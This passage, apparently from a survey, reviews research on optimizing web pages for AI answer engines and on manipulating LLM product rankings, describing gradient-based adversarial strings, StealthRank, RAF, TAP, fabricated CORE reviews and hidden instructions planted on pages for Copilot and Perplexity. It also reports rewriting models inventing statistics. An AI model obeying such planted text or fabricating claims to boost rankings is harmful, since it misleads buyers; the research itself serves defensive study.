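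In a different experiment, the researchers rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, pages that Google had ranked fifth increased their share of the answer by 115.1%, while pages ranked first lost 30.3% of theirs. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. A relative gain looks large when the starting share is small. For example, a page that goes from 4% of an answer to 8.6% also gains 115%. Because the shares always add up to 1, any share the fifth page gains must come from the others. Aggarwal and colleagues present this as good news for small publishers, who struggle to collect the links that lift a page in Google's rankings. Readers benefit only if Google had been ranking the better pages too low, which the experiment did not measure.

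Some of the most effective rewrites also changed what the page claimed. The paper describes its sample rewrites as adding no substantial new information. But in one, on whether robots should replace human workers, the model added a claim that robotic involvement had increased by 70% over the last decade. That figure was not in the original passage, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. In another, on Swiss chocolate, the model attributed a consumption figure to a survey by a named research group, and visibility rose by 132.4%. A site owner who has real data can use these tactics honestly, but a language model given only the page and an instruction to add statistics may make them up.

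### Letting models work out the rules

The nine tactics began as researchers' guesses about what a reader model prefers. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a procedure meant to learn those preferences from the engine's own answers.

First, a simulated engine answers a question from five fixed pages. The software finds the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most, and a language model compares them and explains why one might have received a larger share. The model then reduces its explanation to a few short observations. After tens of thousands of comparisons, it merges the observations in repeated batches until it has a single list, and removes any rules that are ambiguous or look accidental. One remaining rule is to cover a topic comprehensively. Another, from shopping questions,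 is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

The explaining model has no access to the engine's internals, so its explanations are also guesses. The evidence for the rules is how pages perform after a model rewrites them to follow those rules. In the simpler version of AutoGEO, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a page and the list of rules and does the rewriting. Another version uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that costs about 0.7% as much to run. It is first trained to imitate the large model's rewrites. It then generates several versions of a page and is rewarded for those that gain visibility, follow the rules and keep the original's key points.

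With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reader model, the rewritten page had these shares of the answer, in percent:

| Questions | No rewriting | Best hand-written tactic | AutoGEO, large model | AutoGEO, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.32 | 22.99 | 34.05 | 25.25 |
| General (GEO-Bench) | 19.44 | 23.73 | 34.92 | 27.12 |
| Research | 20.18 | 27.75 | 43.76 | 38.53 |

GEO-Bench is the question set that Aggarwal and colleagues published with their paper. Wu and colleagues' headline gain of 35.99% is measured against the best hand-written tactic and averaged over all three question sets and both versions of AutoGEO. Compared with an unrewritten page, the large model increased the page's share by about 80% on GEO-Bench and more than doubled it on research questions.

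The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude models shared between 79% and 84% of their topics on the same questions. Rules for different subjects overlapped less, with shopping rules sharing only 35% to 40% of their topics with the other two sets. A site owner therefore loses less by not knowing which engine a customer uses than by applying research-style rules to a shop.

AutoGEO gives every page the same rules for a given engine and subject. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, found that the best tactic varied greatly from page to page, and that a fixed set of nine failed to help in nearly half of their test cases. Trying many tactics on every page would require a great many answers from the engine, which is slow and expensive. Their system replaces most of those trials with a critic, a small language model that reads a question, a page and a proposed tactic and predicts how much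 the page's share would rise. It works in four steps:

1. The critic learns from a set of existing results, in which the engine has already answered questions with and without each starting tactic.
2. A second model invents variations on the tactics, changing the tone, the layout or the constraints on the rewriter. The critic scores the variations, and only the most promising ones and a few random ones go to the engine.
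3. The engine's results correct the critic and help decide which tactics enter an archive. The archive keeps the best tactic of each type, such as an assertive tone combined with bullet lists, so an unusual tactic can survive for the pages it suits.
4. To rewrite a page, the critic picks the tactic with the highest predicted gain, and a larger model applies it. The critic then looks at the new version and picks again, for up to three rounds.

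The critic let AgenticGEO reach 98.1% of its best score with 700 results from the engine, 41.2% of the full amount. Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 46.4% over unrewritten pages across three question sets and two simulated engines. The lead over rival methods is smaller. On GEO-Bench, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the reader model, AgenticGEO scored 25.48, against 20.21 for no rewriting, 23.71 for AutoGEO and 23.76 for simply adding quotations. Its lead was wider on questions from two sets it had not trained on.

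Site owners may not be able to reproduce even the smaller lead, because the rewriter and the critic both receive the user's question, while a site owner has to write the page before anyone asks it. Reported percentages in this field can also vary widely between papers. AutoGEO's gain on GEO-Bench was about 17% in this comparison and about 80% in its own paper. The two papers used different reader models and different collections of web pages, and their implementations of AutoGEO may differ too.

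### Rewriting product listings

A shopping assistant often returns an ordered list of products, so a seller can measure success by how many places a product moves up. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) took 13,746 requests for product advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods, such as one for a toaster that won't throw the toast onto the floor. They had language models reword the requests for a shopping agent and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, they chose one of the ten listings at random and had a model rewrite it without seeing the request. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick then acted as shopping engines and ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite. The score is the listing's old place minus its new one, so moving from fifth to third counts as +2.

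The researchers first asked chatbots in one sentence to make the description rank higher, as a busy seller might. Averaged over the five engines, descriptions rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 0.57 places and those rewritten by GPT-5 rose 0.56, while those rewritten by GPT-4o-mini fell 0.36. The researchers then wrote fifteen more elaborate prompts based on common GEO advice and gave them all to GPT-4.1. Only four did at least as well as the one-sentence request, which had lowered descriptions by 0.03 places with that model. The best of them, which imitates the formatting of a chatbot's own output, raised descriptions by 0.14 places. An authoritative tone lowered them by 0.64 places and an advertising style by 1.8. A prompt that turned the listing into a short story, which the researchers included because they expected it to fail, lowered them by more than four.

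GPT-4.1 then revised the prompts over several rounds. In each round, one instance rewrote 100 listings using the current prompt, and four engines ranked the results. Another instance read the scores from all rounds so far and drafted a new prompt, meant to improve results on the engine where the current prompt did worst without doing worse where it did best. GPT-5 and Claude ranked only the final versions. Of the 75 combinations of prompt and engine, 63 improved.

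The fifteen starting prompts had little in common, but the improved versions converged on one strategy. They tell the rewriter to aim openly at search ranking, use words that buyers are likely to use, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan, and keep the facts. Bagga and colleagues call this a transferable playbook because it improved bad prompts on every engine, including the two not used in training. But eleven of the fifteen improved prompts on GPT-5, and ten on Claude, still left the listing slightly lower than no rewriting. The best improved prompt gained about 0.29 places on average over the five engines, roughly half of what a seller gained with a one-sentence prompt to GPT-5 or Claude. The optimiser used GPT-4.1 as its rewriter, so a stronger model might have gained more from the same strategy.

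A gain of half a place among ten is modest, but a seller could repeat it across thousands of listings. The ranking prompt included an instruction to demote descriptions that looked misleading or manipulative, which may have lowered those written with some of the more aggressive prompts by a few places.

### Whether the gains hold

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the tactics of Aggarwal and colleagues, except keyword stuffing, on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. The questions covered retail products, video games, books, general web searches, news and debates. The researchers added two tactics of their own, one that combines the others and one that puts a short summary at the top of the page to guide the model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages, and either GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. The researchers counted how many places earlier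 the answer cited a page after rewriting.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three of the 54 combinations of tactic and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The summary moved retail pages up by 0.36 places and video game pages by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved retail pages up by 0.18. No tactic helped significantly on web, news or debate questions. Adding statistics moved debate pages back by 0.80 places. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers, no tactic helped significantly, and most moved retail pages back by about half a place.

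Moving an unaltered page to the front of the reader model's input had a much larger effect. On GPT-4o-mini, it improved the page's citation by 2.77 places in retail, 1.54 in debates and 0.87 on web questions. In practice, an answer engine's search and reranking steps decide the order of pages, so Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimization still matters more than rewriting for the model.

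These results look hard to reconcile with gains of 30% or 40%. One explanation is that the studies measure different things, since an answer can spend more words on a page without citing it any sooner. E-GEO, which measures citation position as C-SEO Bench does, found similarly small effects. The studies also used different models and documents. Puerto and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that the two studies agree because the first GEO paper's position-adjusted scores show a general decrease. Those scores are lower than the plain word-count scores, but not lower than the scores of unrewritten pages. Pages with added quotations scored 27.8 before the adjustment and 27.2 after it, while unrewritten pages scored only 19.3.

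### When the page has to be found first

All these simulations placed the rewritten page directly in the reader model's context. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of pages in this way as the standard way to compare GEO methods, because it separates the effect of the rewriting from variation in search results. On the web, rewriting a page can also change whether the engine finds it.

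*SAGEO Arena* tests both effects together. Its simulated engine searches 171,003 real web pages, mostly by matching words, passes the best 100 passages to a reranker, and gives the top ten to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer. For each of 2,700 questions, the researchers chose one page at random from those GPT-5-mini received. The same model rewrote that page without seeing the question, using one of ten methods, including AutoGEO, and the researchers ran the whole search again. In one version of the test, the model rewrote only the body text, and in another only the structural fields (the title, search-result description, headings and machine-readable labels).

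| Version of the page | Top 20 at retrieval | Top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer | Cited, if it reached the reader model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Body text rewritten, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Body text rewritten by AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Structural fields rewritten, average of ten methods | 71% | 83% | 52% | 63% |
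| Both rewritten, with separate aims for each step | 75% | 80% | 58% | 73% |

The last column is the citation rate divided by the rate in the column before it. The reader model was more likely to cite a page it saw if AutoGEO had rewritten that page, but far fewer rewritten pages reached the model. This may explain why AutoGEO can do so well in one test and so badly in another. Part of the higher citation rate among pages the model saw may come from selection, since the rewritten pages that got through the search were probably the ones that suited the question best.

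Rewriting hurt retrieval because the new text no longer used the searcher's words. One rewrite turned "eating" into "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" into "somnolence", terms few people search for. AutoGEO also made pages much longer, so the relevant words became a smaller part of the text. Structural fields helped because they are short and full of names and numbers that match a query. But when the researchers had the reader model quote its evidence, most quotations came from the body text, so a page needs both structural fields and body text to do well.

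The reranking figures exaggerate the damage. The researchers chose only pages already in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out of the top ten but never bring one in. Any random change would have lowered the 100% figure. A page ranked fifteenth would have better odds than the table implies, because it could move into the top ten.

The steep fall in AutoGEO's retrieval also depends on the type of search. When the researchers replaced word matching with a dense retriever, which compares passages by meaning, the share of AutoGEO's pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. When they combined the two methods, as commercial engines probably do, it fell from 67% to 63%. Rewriting only the body text did not reliably improve retrieval in any version of the test. It also did not help when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader model, and the average citation rate fell from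 77% to 68%.

The reranker ranked pages lower when rewriting broadened them beyond what the user had asked or moved the direct answer further down. Shopping was the only subject in which every method lowered the citation rate. The researchers suspect that product pages already suit their customers, and that rewriting makes the pages less like the casual questions people ask about gifts and gadgets.

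The results also depended on which model rewrote the page. Llama 3.3 70B wrote short pages packed with keywords, averaging 296 words against 782 for GPT-5-mini, and its version ranked highest at retrieval more often than GPT-5-mini's or Qwen3-80B's. But when the reader model chose which pages to cite, Llama's version did best of the three 7% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5-mini's. Llama's pages often repeated the words of a question without answering it.

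The method in the last row of the table follows from these findings. It puts names and figures from the body into the structural fields, moves the main claim to the top, replaces vague pronouns with the subject's name, and leaves alone fields that are already clear. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, a relative gain of 16% and the largest the researchers report for the full search. They designed the method after studying this same simulation.

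Guerra and colleagues, and Chen and Koudas, also detected little or no link between page features and citation in their studies of live products. Neither team rewrote existing pages and measured the change, so both could have missed a modest effect.

### When competitors rewrite too

Most of these gains go to a single page whose competitors stay unchanged. For the two tactics and two subjects with the largest gains, Puerto and colleagues also applied the same tactic to one of ten competing documents, then to two, and so on up to all ten. The average gain per rewritten document fell steadily as more were rewritten and approached zero when all ten had been.

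For a ranking, this result is partly arithmetic. If ten products fill ten places, one can rise only when another falls, so the average change is zero. Rewriting may still change which products benefit, as it did when Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages and the fifth gained at the expense of the first. But the sellers as a group gain nothing and have to pay for the work. A seller who opts out does worse than before because the others have moved up, so each has a reason to join in even after the advantage has gone.

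Bagga and colleagues studied one seller at a time and leave open whether widespread use would lead to an arms race or a stable balance, and whether it would make listings more or less informative. Sellers would also be under pressure to find the next tactic before their rivals do, and AgenticGEO automates that search.

### What a reader loses when only the presentation changes

A clearer page can help everyone, as when the antivirus maker puts its genuine laboratory results in a table. In the AutoGEO experiments with Gemini as the reader model, answers to research questions covered slightly more of the expected key points after pages were rewritten, 42.4% compared with 40.3%. The answers also scored slightly higher for clarity and insight. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method improves visibility without harming answers.

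The results are less reassuring with Claude 3 Haiku as the reader model. Precision, one of two scores for how faithfully an answer reflects its sources, fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on research questions and from 83.5% to 78.8% on GEO-Bench, although it rose on shopping questions. The paper does not explain the fall. A user could not tell that the extra errors came from rewriting one of the five sources.

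When a rewritten page takes up more of an AI answer, readers also lose information from other pages, because the answer has limited room. If an antivirus maker's page grows from a fifth of the answer to a third, less space is left for independent tests, rival products or user complaints. The user may then choose a different program, even if every sentence in the answer is true. Visibility scores do not distinguish better evidence from better presentation.

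Some changes in presentation alter the content in ways that a fact-check would miss. For an authoritative rewrite, *SAGEO Arena* instructs the model to make statements definitive while staying accurate. But if a page says that a product may slow down older computers, removing "may" changes the claim, even though no number has changed. Simplifying the language can also remove this kind of qualification.

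Researchers usually check for this kind of drift by comparing the old and new text as a whole. Yuan and colleagues found that AutoGEO's rewrites strayed noticeably further from the originals than those of most other methods, and suggest that it loses information in achieving some of its gains. They report that their own system avoids this loss, based on an automatic score for similarity of meaning, but a long page with one altered figure would still score highly on such a test. For E-GEO, three volunteers compared 100 rewritten listings with the originals and rated their faithfulness at 91.1 out of 100 on average, with none below 77. That is a good result for an automatic method, but it also means that the typical rewrite was not entirely faithful, even with an explicit instruction to keep the facts.

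References, precise figures and quotations have long been some evidence that an author did research, because the author usually had to look them up. Once a rewriting model adds them to every page to make it more visible in AI answers, readers can no longer use them to tell which authors did the research. This affects people who click through from an AI answer to check a source, as well as people who reach the page without using an answer engine.

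## Changing which product a model ranks first

Honest rewriting moves a product only slightly up a model's list of recommendations. In the shopping tests by Bagga and colleagues, the best simple rewrites raised a product by a little over half a place among ten. Other researchers have looked for text that moves a product much further, whether or not it tells a buyer anything useful.

### One listing among ten

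In most of these experiments, a user asks for a recommendation, and the software gives a model the question along with eight or ten product listings to rank. One seller can add text to one listing, often no more than a sentence or two, but cannot change the question, the company's instructions or the other listings. As in most of the rewriting tests, the seller's page is already among those the model receives.

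Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, define the seller's aim precisely. If the list has n products, the product that the answer names in position i scores n − i + 1, and a product that the answer leaves out scores 0. First place among eight therefore scores 8. The order changes from run to run, because the model's output is partly random and because the software may shuffle the listings, so the seller tries to raise the average score:

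maximise E[S(target)] over all texts a in A

Here A is the set of texts the seller could plausibly add, such as those below a certain length. Most later papers instead report the product's average position, where lower is better. A product placed at random would average 5.5 in a list of ten and 4.5 in a list of eight.

Pfrommer and colleagues also examined what determines the ranking when no one tries to manipulate it. They collected manufacturers' own web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo swap the names so that one brand's page described another brand's product. Mixing names, pages and positions in the list let them separate the effects of each factor. Models differed considerably in how much each factor affected their rankings, so a text that puts a product first on one model may do little on another.

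### Searching with the model's weights

The earliest methods need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Developers of open models publish these weights, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main products private.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines. The user asked for an affordable one. The target machine cost $199, and the model almost never listed it. The researchers put a row of placeholder symbols into its listing and replaced them step by step to reduce this quantity:

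loss = −log P(the answer begins with "1." and the target's name)

This objective rewards only an answer that opens with the target. At each step, the software calculates which replacement tokens (the word fragments that models read) would reduce the loss most, and swaps one of them in. The technique, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, came from research on breaking models' safety training. The result is a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a person.

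Within 100 steps, the $199 machine went from unlisted to first place, but Kumar and Lakkaraju had kept the ten machines in a fixed order. When they shuffled the order for each of 200 trials, the text improved the machine's rank in about 40% of them and made no difference in about 60%. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the text helped about as often as it hurt. The text was much more robust when they also shuffled the machines while searching for it. They did not test a live search product.

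Anyone reading the listing would notice the gibberish. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, therefore added two more aims to the objective. Their method minimises

E = 50 × E(rank) + 1 × E(fluency) + 5 × E(words)

The first term is low when the answer is likely to open with the target's name, as before. The fluency term is low when each token is one that the model would expect to come next. The last term penalises phrases such as "top choice", which a keyword filter might look for. (The formula printed for this term has the sign reversed, so it would reward such phrases, but the description makes the intention clear.)

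StealthRank does not swap tokens one at a time. It represents the text as a table of scores for every possible token at every position, and adjusts the scores with Langevin dynamics:

new scores = old scores − step size × gradient of E + random noise

The gradient moves the scores towards a lower E. The noise keeps the search from settling too early on a mediocre text, and the method reduces this noise in stages. After 2,000 steps, the software takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

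The researchers tested this on lists of eight and ten products with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral, DeepSeek and Vicuna. The target's average position was between 1.46 and 2.50. In a smaller test with coffee machines on Llama-3.1, optimising for rank alone gave an average position of 1.6, but 62% of the candidate texts contained a banned phrase. Optimising with all three terms gave an average position of 1.2, and about 6% of the texts contained a banned phrase, so avoiding suspicious words did not worsen the product's rank.

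Rank Anything First (RAF), a method from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), writes the text one token at a time from left to right. For each token, it first uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates that seem likely to raise the target's rank or to read naturally. It then tries each candidate, measures both effects exactly and chooses among the best with some randomness. Readability counts for more when one next word is far more probable than the rest, because any other word would stand out, and rank counts for more when many words would fit.

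Both aims were necessary. On Llama-3.1, RAF brought the target to an average position of 3.69. Without the readability aim, the average was 5.01 because the search became unstable. Without the ranking aim, it was 5.81, so simply making a description longer did not help.

Xing and colleagues also reran the two older methods on ten-product lists of books, cameras and coffee machines. They used the same four open models as Tang and colleagues, allowed 30 tokens of added text and shuffled the products each time.

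| Method | Average position of the target, lowest to highest over 12 tests | Tests with an average better than 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RAF | 2.36 to 5.33 | 12 |
| StealthRank | 4.34 to 7.34 | 5 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 5.59 to 6.91 | 0 |

StealthRank did far worse here than in its own paper, on the same models and much the same product data. Xing and colleagues say the earlier evaluations always put the target product last in the list, but Tang and colleagues describe testing it at random positions, so the two accounts conflict. StealthRank may also have done worse because its best texts often appeared early in the optimisation and got worse later, as the scores stopped corresponding to sensible words. Xiyang Hu worked on both methods, so this was not a hostile replication. An average rank of 1.46 looks like a best case, and an average near 5.5 means the text had no effect.

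A seller can tune text this way only on an open model, but most shoppers use closed ones, so the text has to work on models it wasn't tuned on. RAF's camera texts, written on Llama-3.1, did nearly as well on the other three open models, with average ranks from 3.32 to 3.92. On GPT-5.1, a closed model, RAF's average rank was 5.76 and StealthRank's was 5.95. Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness, but both figures are slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect without manipulation. They do not claim that RAF reliably works on closed models.

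### Writing text without the weights

A seller without the weights can still ask the model a question and see what it recommends. Pfrommer and colleagues automated this trial and error with a second model. This attacking model proposes some text, the software adds it to the start of the target's page, and the recommending model ranks the products. The attacking model then suggests new versions based on how well each attempt worked. The attempts form a tree, and the method drops the weaker branches, so the researchers who first used it against safety training named it Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

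Pfrommer and colleagues report that TAP reliably promoted products that had ranked low, and that the texts also worked on Perplexity's models with web access. When Tang and colleagues ran TAP on their four open models, the target product's average rank was between 2.07 and 2.84 in lists of eight. This is close to StealthRank's result, though TAP does not use the model's weights.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested two live assistants, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They published about 50 pages on their own website, with fictitious cameras, books and news and manipulating text they wrote by hand. They then asked the assistants to search the site and recommend something. Most of the manipulating texts were instructions to mention only one product, often in tiny white letters that a visitor would not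 see. Without such an instruction, Copilot recommended both of two similar cameras every time. After the researchers added one to the page for one of the cameras, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because it mentioned the rival less often.

The same trick worked against established brands. Copilot recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time when the alternatives were models from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Adding the instruction to the fictitious camera's page raised the rate to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

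Few shoppers would name a website in their question, so these tests didn't show whether a model would find the page on its own. To partly address this, the researchers added a note to their university laboratory's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked about the lab without naming a site. Copilot repeated the claim in all five trials. Three models used through Perplexity repeated it in all 23 trials in which they read the page. But few other pages discuss the lab, and a question about the best camera would bring up far more competing pages.

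The text can also work from a page other than the seller's own. In up to 25% of trials with fictitious news sites, an instruction on a separate page made Copilot cite only the news provider that the researchers wanted to promote. Instructions on a product's own page worked 95% to 100% of the time. The external instruction worked most often when it was on the last page Copilot read, and in 80% of its successes, Copilot did not mention the page that contained it. Such a page may not need to rank high in search results, because in half of the ordinary searches that the researchers examined, Copilot read at least one page that Bing had ranked below tenth.

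Greeting the assistant by name and praising the camera sometimes worked without any instruction. When the praise repeated the user's own words, such as "best camera", it was the only camera in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise. A filter that looks for commands would miss this kind of text.

These results describe products from early 2024. The researchers told the companies about the problem that March, and Microsoft said it was building more protections. In the more recent sandbox tests by Luo and colleagues, planted instructions had almost no effect.

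Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a method called CORE in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* and report the largest effects on recent commercial models. They collected the top ten Amazon results for each of 3,000 products in 15 categories and always tried to promote the tenth. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, accessed through their APIs, ranked the ten products. Without manipulation, the tenth product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the most effective kind of text, it came first in 80.3% of trials and in the top three in 86.6%.

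CORE can write three kinds of text:

- A string of 20 tokens, optimised with the weights of Llama-3.1 after the researchers showed it examples of how the target model ranks products. In the categories where this did best, it put the product first in a little over a third of trials.
- A piece of reasoning that explains why the product should come first. A language model drafts it, the software adds it to the listing, and the draft goes through revisions until the ranking is close enough to the one the seller wants.
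- A customer review. The same kind of reasoning becomes a first-person account of someone who bought the product and compared it with alternatives, although nobody did.

The reasoning and review texts put the target product first in roughly 80% of trials or more. CORE did far better than RAF, which failed on GPT-5.1, but the two tests differ in ways that favour CORE. CORE revises its text with feedback from the target model, while RAF's text came from a different, smaller model. Each CORE text is also tuned to one list of ten products with the target in last place, whereas a seller on the web would not know the other nine products or their order. Jin and colleagues did not test CORE on a live shopping assistant, where Amazon's listings would change between the tuning and a customer's question.

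The review text may have worked because a model that ranks cameras from their descriptions cannot try them, so a supposed buyer's account is useful evidence if true. The model cannot check that account, just as the security agents in the study by Park and colleagues could not check claims about software they could not run.

### What a reader or a filter would notice

Researchers usually measure how natural a text looks by its perplexity, which captures how surprising each token is to a language model:

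perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it) ]

A text has a perplexity of 30 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 30. Ordinary product text scores about 30 in Jin and colleagues' data. A filter can easily flag listings with very high perplexity.

Tang and colleagues compared three methods on this measure and counted how many final texts contained any of the obviously promotional phrases on their list. The ranges cover the four open models and both sets of products.

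| Method | Average position | Perplexity of the added text | Texts with a flagged phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's token search | 3.50 to 5.80 | 1,726 to 195,940 | 1% to 30% |
| TAP (an attacking model writes the text) | 2.07 to 4.30 | 13 to 35 | 50% to 76% |
| StealthRank | 1.46 to 2.50 | 51 to 110 | 10% to 48% |

A perplexity filter would immediately catch the text produced by the token search. It would pass TAP's fluent text, but a short list of banned phrases would catch more than half of that. StealthRank's text is harder to catch with either filter, but the samples that Xing and colleagues print include broken words and half-finished sentences, which a shopper would probably take for a software error.

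RAF's texts read much better than StealthRank's. Volunteers who compared the two in random order found RAF's more fluent and less obviously manipulative. They did not compare either with genuine listings, so the result does not show that people would fail to notice RAF's texts. RAF's perplexity scores, between 11 and 29, look lower than StealthRank's partly because Xing and colleagues score the added text together with the original description, so odd wording in the added text raises the score less. Scores from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different models and score different stretches of text.

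RAF sometimes adds the same stock phrases, such as a mention of a stainless steel body, to unrelated products. This repetition is visible only across many listings. A marketplace could search for it, but such phrases are also common in honest advertising.

CORE's reviews had a perplexity close to that of ordinary text, while its optimised strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000. A filter for unnatural language cannot catch false claims written in natural language. One of RAF's sample texts includes the claim that a book won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, which fits a book listing, and the method's objective includes no check on whether claims are true. A person could look up the prize, but could not easily check an invented buyer's opinion.

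Visitors to a page can't see hidden instructions, but software that looks for tiny white text or typical command phrases should find them easily. Nestaas and colleagues expect these checks to miss some attacks, because the text does not have to be invisible.

Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a manipulated ranking is even harder to recognise from the answer alone, because there is no correct order to compare it with.

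### When every seller does it

If manipulation works for one seller, its competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the four pages contained planted text. A seller did better by adding planted text, no matter how many competitors already had. But each manipulator gained less as the number grew, and when all four pages contained planted text, every product was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several such texts.

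This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, expresses it as a model with two sellers who share a market worth 1. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds, c its cost, and β the share of the market's value that remains if both attacks succeed and spoil the answers. A seller's payoff is then

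- 1/2 if neither attacks
- p + (1 − p)/2 − c if it attacks alone
- (1 − p)/2 if only its rival attacks
- 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both attack

Suppose attacks succeed half the time, cost 5% of the market's value, and leave 40% of it when both succeed (p = 0.5, c = 0.05, β = 0.4). Each cell gives the payoffs of A and B in that order:

| | B holds back | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.70 |
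| **A manipulates** | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |

A does better by manipulating whether B holds back (0.70 against 0.50) or manipulates (0.375 against 0.25). B has the same choice, so both manipulate and each gets 0.375 instead of the 0.50 each would get if both held back. The dilemma holds while c is below p/2 − (1 − β)p²/2. This condition can fail if attacks nearly always succeed and ruin most of the market when both succeed. A seller whose rival is already manipulating then does better by not manipulating.

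Sellers who meet repeatedly might restrain each other through the threat of retaliation. In Hu's basic version, each seller holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Let δ be how much a seller values the next period's profit compared with this one's. Holding back pays if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

In the example, the threshold is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. A seller who values next period's profit at 70% of today's would hold back, and one who values it at 50% would attack.

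The formula implies that a weak defence of a search engine can be worse than none, at least in this model. For a seller with δ = 0.6, and with the same cost and damage as before, the threshold is 0.58 if attacks succeed 90% of the time. The seller then holds back, because mutual attacks would be so destructive. If a partial defence reduces the success rate to 60%, the threshold rises to 0.61 and attacking becomes profitable. At 20%, the threshold is 0.45 and the seller holds back again.

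### How well the dilemma fits real sellers

The warning about weak defences applies only if the sellers were restraining each other in the first place. In a single round, rivals cannot retaliate and the gain from attacking alone is p/2 − c, so any defence that lowers the success rate p makes manipulation less attractive.

Sellers can retaliate only if they know who attacked them. Hu's model lets sellers see each other's moves, but Hu notes that real sellers see only public signals, such as their position in the answers or the traffic that reaches them, and that this would make restraint harder. An antivirus maker that drops from first to third place cannot tell whether a rival planted text, the engine changed its model or another program improved. Identifying an attacker is even harder when the planted text is on an unrelated page that the answer never mentions. A fraudulent seller who can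 close one shop and open another also has little reason to fear retaliation. Restraint among sellers is therefore unlikely to last unless a search company or a regulator enforces it.

The collective loss is less certain than the individual gain. If the number of buyers stays fixed, sellers as a group lose only what they spend on the attacks, as with the rewriting tactics that Puerto and colleagues tested. They lose more only if the answers get so bad that people buy less. Nestaas and colleagues measured how often the engines recommended each product, not how much people bought. When Copilot recommends one camera instead of two, someone who wanted one camera may still buy one. But if an engine refuses to recommend anything, as Claude 3 Opus often did, some buyers will go elsewhere, and sellers on other channels will benefit.

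The payoff table leaves out the buyer. When Kumar and Lakkaraju's shopper asked for something affordable, the manipulated answer ranked a $199 machine above others that cost $59 or less. The buyer loses from this even when sellers' total sales stay the same.

Hu's basic model also treats the two sellers as identical. Copilot recommended the fictitious camera far less often than the famous brands until the researchers manipulated its page, so an unknown firm starts at a disadvantage and has more to gain. It might even prefer a market where everyone manipulates to one where rankings depend on brand names, in which case it would face no dilemma. Hu extends the analysis to unequal sellers and to more than two sellers, but real markets have many small sellers, each with little influence on whether the others hold back.

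Attacks are probably cheap. Hu cites costs of about $15, $50 and $450 for model queries in Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments. For a group of questions worth $1,000 in profit, a $450 attack would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to pay for itself in a single round. For questions worth $100,000, a $15 attack would pay for itself with a success rate of 0.03%. These figures leave out the cost of getting caught, because the experiments had no penalties.

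The success rate is the weakest part of the argument. Hu estimates that StealthRank's results correspond to a rate between 80% and 95%, using the formula

p = (K − average position) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of products. But a product in a random position in a list of ten has an average of 5.5, and the formula gives it a success rate of 50% without any attack. Hu also cites the 95% to 100% for instructions on a product's own page in Nestaas and colleagues' tests, which involved 2024 products and questions that named the researchers' website. On GPT-5.1, RAF's text did nothing measurable. If attacks rarely succeed, then p/2 is smaller than c, and no seller has a reason to start.

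CORE's results on four commercial models suggest that a seller who can query the target model many times and write a convincing fake review can still succeed. Sellers therefore seem to have a real incentive to use that kind of text, but the incentive is much weaker for text tuned on a small open model.

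## Instructions to AI agents planted in web pages

The fake reviews in the CORE experiments had to make a product look like a good choice, but a planted instruction only has to get the reader model to treat it as a command.

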